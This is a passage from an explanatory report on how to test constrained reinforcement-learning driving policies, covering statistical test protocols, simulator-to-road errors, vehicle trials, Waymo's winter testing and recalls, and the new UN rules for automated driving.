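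Feng and colleagues found a related problem in their experiments. When the network trained on drives it had generated, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They avoided this by generating the training drives with a fixed rule.

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on the rate of dangerous cases instead of the rate itself. A classifier learns a region that contains every dangerous case, along with some harmless ones, and importance sampling then estimates the probability of the whole region. The limit is guaranteed if making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. This is true of grip, since less grip always makes braking worse. It can be false for road users, because a cyclist who crosses faster may be out of the lane before the car arrives.

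A simpler precaution is to draw a fifth of the test drives from ordinary traffic. No weight can then exceed 5, so one unexpected crash can't change the estimate as much. But the tester still needs tens of thousands of drives before they are likely to include a crash caused by hard braking on snow. Importance sampling is therefore best for measuring known dangers precisely, while covering arrays and adversarial search are better for finding unknown ones.

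### A test protocol

A tester has to make most of the decisions before training starts, because a choice made after seeing the results can favour one policy.

1. **Fix the cost limit.** The tester writes down the ODD, the categories, what counts as cost, the limit and the minimum progress. The limit should be the same for every method. When Tomilin and colleagues changed it from 25 to 15 or 35 for PPO-Lagrangian, the stricter limit reduced the reward by more than the looser one raised it.
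2. **Hold out conditions.** Some held-out tests should combine familiar values in new ways, such as snow with fog when training included each only separately. Others should contain a value that training never included, such as ice. If a policy passes the first group and fails the second, it can combine what it has learned but does not cope with something new.
3. **Train each method several times.** Five runs are a sensible minimum and ten are better. Every method should get the same effort in choosing its settings, using only the training conditions. On a block-pushing task in CRAX, one change to a general PPO setting raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake the previous leader.
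4. **Search for dangerous combinations.** The tester covers all triples where possible, repeats each several times, and adds adversarial scenarios. Crashes found this way show where to test further, but they don't measure a crash rate.
5. **Measure each condition with new drives.** The results list collisions, drives, the upper confidence limit and progress for every condition and every training run.
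6. **Apply the pass rule stated in advance.** If a policy fails and the developer changes it, the next test needs new drives.

A pass rule that allows no collisions rejects good policies. Suppose the collision rate limit is 1% in each of 30 conditions, and the tester requires 299 collision-free drives in each. A policy with a true collision rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would average about nine collisions over the 8,970 drives and would pass roughly once in 8,000 attempts.

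With 1,000 drives per condition, the tester can allow up to four collisions in each and still conclude with 95% confidence that each collision rate is below 1%. The same policy then passes in all 30 conditions about 90% of the time. A policy with a collision rate of 1% or more in any condition has at most a 3% chance of passing. This larger test takes 30,000 drives instead of 8,970.

That 3% applies to a single attempt. If a developer retrains an unsafe policy 24 times without making it any safer and tests each version, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%. The tester should therefore publish the number of attempts with the result. If the claim is about a training method, the tester also needs to report how many of the method's training runs passed, since a single good policy may be the best of ten.

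## From simulation to test tracks and public roads

A policy that passes this protocol has stayed within its cost limit in a simulator. It will stay within that limit on a real road only if the simulated car, sensors and people behave enough like the real ones. Small differences matter because the best constrained policy often uses its whole cost limit, leaving no margin for simulator errors.

### Four errors that break a constraint

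Suppose a car comes round a corner at 14 m/s and a parked van blocks the lane 22 metres ahead. In the simulator, the car reacts after half a second, brakes at 7 m/s² and stops after 21 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Error | In the simulator | On the road | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre forces | The car brakes at 7 m/s² | It brakes at 6 m/s² | Hits the van at 14 km/h |
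| Actuator delay | The brakes act at once | They act 0.2 seconds after the command | Hits the van at 18 km/h |
| Sensor behaviour | The camera detects the van at 22 metres | It detects the van at 20 metres | Hits the van at 13 km/h |
| Reactions of others | A driver 14 metres behind reacts in 0.5 seconds | The driver reacts in 1.5 seconds | The car behind hits the ego vehicle at 36 km/h |

If one drive in ten contains such a van, any one of these errors raises the collision rate from zero to 0.10, twice a limit of 0.05. Errors also add up, and with the weaker braking and the delay together, the car hits the van at 25 km/h.

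A stricter cost limit in training would not help here, because the simulated car never hits the van, so there is no cost to reduce. A shield that assumes the same braking would let the car approach the van in the same way. The designer can instead add a cost for stopping within a few metres of an obstacle, or vary the braking strength and delay during training. Either change favours a policy that takes the corner more slowly.

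### Repeating a manoeuvre on a track

To check a simulator, a tester performs a manoeuvre on a track and records the commands and the car's motion. The tester then gives the simulated car the same commands from the same starting speed and compares its motion with the real car's. The policy should not be in control during this comparison, because it could correct for a simulator error and so hide it.

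Braking from a single speed is not enough to check a simulator, because the wrong delay and deceleration can together give the right stopping distance. Suppose the real car brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it stops from 14 m/s in about 19 metres. A simulated car with no delay and braking of 5.1 m/s² stops in the same distance. But from 8 m/s, the real car needs 6.9 metres and the simulated car 6.3. The tester therefore has to brake from several speeds, use some of the runs to set the simulator's values and keep the others to check them. Runs that combine braking with steering also matter, because both use the same tyre grip.

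After these checks, the policy can drive the same course on the track and in the simulator. If its near misses and smallest gaps differ between the two, the simulated cost is unreliable even when the stopping distances match.

Sensor errors should be measured separately. *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) prepared a policy trained in CARLA for a real van with a single front camera. The policy takes an overhead map of the scene as input, so a program builds one from the camera image. The study compared this map with the true one in 200 CARLA frames, dividing the area the two maps share by the total area they cover together. The result was 0.35 for the road but below 0.01 for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, so the map almost never put a road user in the right place.

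On real footage, the mapped road area had an average overlap of 0.944 from one frame to the next. This shows that the map is stable, but not that it is accurate, because a map with the same mistake in every frame would also score well.

### Steps between simulation and traffic

Testers usually replace the simulated parts with real ones in stages, so that they can find an error before it endangers anyone.

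| Step | What becomes real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware in the loop | The car's computer, and often its steering and brake controllers | Delays and lost messages |
| Human drivers in a simulator | People's decisions | Reactions that the driver model lacks |
| Mixed-reality track | The car, its tyres and the road surface | Errors in the simulated vehicle |
| Supervised road test | Everything, with a driver ready to take over | Situations that nobody simulated |

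The first step typically includes measuring timing. Huang and colleagues found that the van's own computer took 26.8 milliseconds from image processing to command, within the 50 milliseconds available for each decision. This excludes the time to capture the image and send the command to the vehicle, so the full delay before the van brakes is longer.

Yan and colleagues had ten volunteers drive the ego vehicle in a simulator that moves in three directions and rotates about three axes. The volunteers provide a human score to compare with the policy's. To learn how people react to the policy, a tester has to put them in the other cars. Professional drivers can also judge a policy's style. *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control* (2026) describes a racing policy that must stay close to expert driving, and reports that the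 policy's behaviour agreed with feedback from professional racers. This constraint does not limit harm directly.

Mcity, a well-known test track at the University of Michigan, is a 13-hectare mock town with signalled junctions, a roundabout, gravel roads, movable building fronts and dummy pedestrians. In a mixed-reality test, such as the track experiments by Feng and colleagues, a computer adds virtual traffic to a real car's data, so a virtual cyclist can run a red light without endangering anyone. But if the computer sends the cyclist's position straight to the driving software, the test does not show whether the camera would have detected a real cyclist.

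Supervised road tests add real people and weather, but the safety driver's takeovers can hide collisions the policy would have caused. If the driver takes over in 4 of 20 trials and no collision occurs, the policy alone would have collided in between 0 and 20% of the 20 trials. The tester can simulate what would have happened without each takeover, but the result then depends on the simulator again.

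### RL policies in real vehicles

Recent experiments have put RL policies into vehicles of several sizes, but the one trained under a cost limit drove the smallest.

| Study | Vehicle and policy | Amount of driving | Conditions | Interventions or failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Full-size van; SAC with a rule-based safety layer | 60 trials | Three simple scenarios on one day, at up to 15 km/h | 11 trials failed; the driver intervened in 4 of 20 at a stop sign |
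| *MILER* | Two vehicles; PPO | 18 km | Obstacle course at 30 to 40 km/h, with gravel and tall grass | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Small robot car; PPO-Lagrangian | 5 runs with random sensor errors | Indoor track | None left the track |

The van drove in Madison, Wisconsin, on 23 December 2025, using a policy trained with DriveVLM-RL and no further training on real data. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials behind another vehicle, 16 of 20 around an obstacle and 15 of 20 at the stop sign. A policy trained with the older VLM-RL reward succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 trials, respectively.

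These rates are much higher than the same system's 27% in CARLA, because the real scenarios were slow and isolated, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and signals. Converting the original policy's outputs into commands that a real vehicle can follow reduced its success rate in CARLA from 57% to 37%, and using the camera-based map reduced it further to 27%. The original policy achieved 20% with the camera map and no adaptation. The increase from 20% to 27%, which the paper calls a relative gain of 35%, was only two more successes in 30 drives, and collisions rose from six to nine.

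It is also unclear how much of the van's safety came from the policy. The safety layer capped the speed and could brake fully if it detected an obstacle nearby. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded images to the policy, its average speed command fell only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h when a pedestrian was near the stop sign. If its commands were similar during the trials, the cap would have held the van at 15 km/h and the emergency brake must have stopped it. The researchers warn that replayed images only approximate real control, and describe the trials as a proof of concept.

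*MILER* (2026) reports a longer test, in which two vehicles each drove a 3-kilometre track three times, past trees, containers, poles and construction barriers and around hairpin bends. The policy had trained with the wheelbase of only one vehicle but drove both comparably well. There were no interventions in the 18 kilometres driven, which rules out intervention rates above about one per 6 kilometres, assuming that repeated laps of one track count as independent.

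### What winter adds

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has tested in real winter weather on a far larger scale. Its tests cover a whole driving system, including sensors, maps, software and remote support, and do not validate any particular safe RL algorithm, but they show which conditions a simulated winter may lack.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes road driving, closed-course tests and simulation. Waymo has its cars practise losing grip on ice on closed courses, and it continues to run simulations after the snow has melted. According to the company, the system distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, slows down when it detects low grip, and shares information about road conditions with other vehicles. Heaters and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear.

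The account reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snow but does not include the number of collisions or interventions, or separate supervised from driverless miles. At the average US crash rate that Feng and colleagues cite, human drivers have about 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles, so even driving that distance without a crash would be weak evidence of safety in snow.

Waymo released footage from six snowy locations after the winter of 2025–26. In Philadelphia, a driver was on board and the street in the video had just been ploughed (Hunt, 2026). The company was still working out where to drop off passengers when snowbanks block the kerb and how each city's road clearance and closures affect its routes. A simulator that only lowers friction and adds snowflakes does not model these problems.

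Road tests also depend on the weather. Denver's winter was warm and dry. *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that data from snowier cities would prepare the whole fleet. A tester could check this by comparing results on matched routes in different cities.

In November 2026, the company turned to Alaska. *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (Alaska News, 2026) reports plans for closed-course tests and data collection in heavy snow. Testing in Fairbanks had begun by the middle of the month, according to *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* (Herbert, 2026). *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (RedState, 2026), an opinion piece that relays local reporting, adds that a specialist sits at the wheel. It also quotes a local transport planner, who lists ice fog, ridges of ploughed snow and lane markings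 hidden under ice among the difficulties.

### Failures in service

Waymo reports that, across 170 million driverless miles, its cars had 13 times fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have. Recalls registered with the US regulator, NHTSA, offer a partial outside check, because they describe faults but not how often each one occurs per mile.

The clearest weather failure involved floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of a 40 mph road, and the water swept it into a creek. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that crews had to pull another car from high water in the city on 4 April. According to the NHTSA report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the software may let a car slow down and then enter standing water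 on higher-speed roads. The failure was therefore that the car continued after responding to the hazard.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) gives the estimated defect rate as 100%, which means that every recalled car had the faulty software, not that every one would drive into a flood. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened weather restrictions and changed the maps, which narrowed the system's operational design domain (ODD) while engineers worked on a full repair.

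Other failures involved temporary changes to the road. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that one recall followed cases of robotaxis passing ramp-closure signs and entering construction zones. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and, separately, for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. That account comes from press reports, including IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026), rather than a regulator's record.

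A cost function that counts only collisions and leaving the road would assign most of these events a cost of zero. A policy could enter a closed lane, ignore a police officer or block a junction and still satisfy its constraint, so the designer has to include such events in the cost before training. None of these recalls concerns snow, but robotaxis have carried few passengers in snow so far.

### What regulators ask for

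In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main evidence that manufacturers must supply:

- an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system
- results from simulation, track tests and trials on real roads
- proof that the test environments, including virtual ones, are credible
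- monitoring and reports of performance after the vehicles enter service

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, also includes a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely. Under the credibility requirement, track comparisons like those above become part of the evidence for approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes guidance on assessing simulators.

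The system must pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. Training a constrained policy requires turning that standard into a cost limit. As a rough benchmark, the average US driver has 1.9 crashes per million miles, or about 1 crash in 100,000 five-mile trips. A limit of 0.05 collisions per drive, as in several examples above, is about 5,000 times higher.

The rules are not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object to draft Regulation No. 185. It takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. These countries accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for identical requirements under a separate agreement that has no mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving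 cars*. GlobalAutoRegs reports that at least two rounds of amendments should follow.

The United States relies more on evidence from vehicles already in use. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a driving system before it enters service. In 2021 the agency ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it can investigate defects and require recalls. The flood recall shows the limits of this approach, since the regulator had no record of the fault until after a car had driven into the water.
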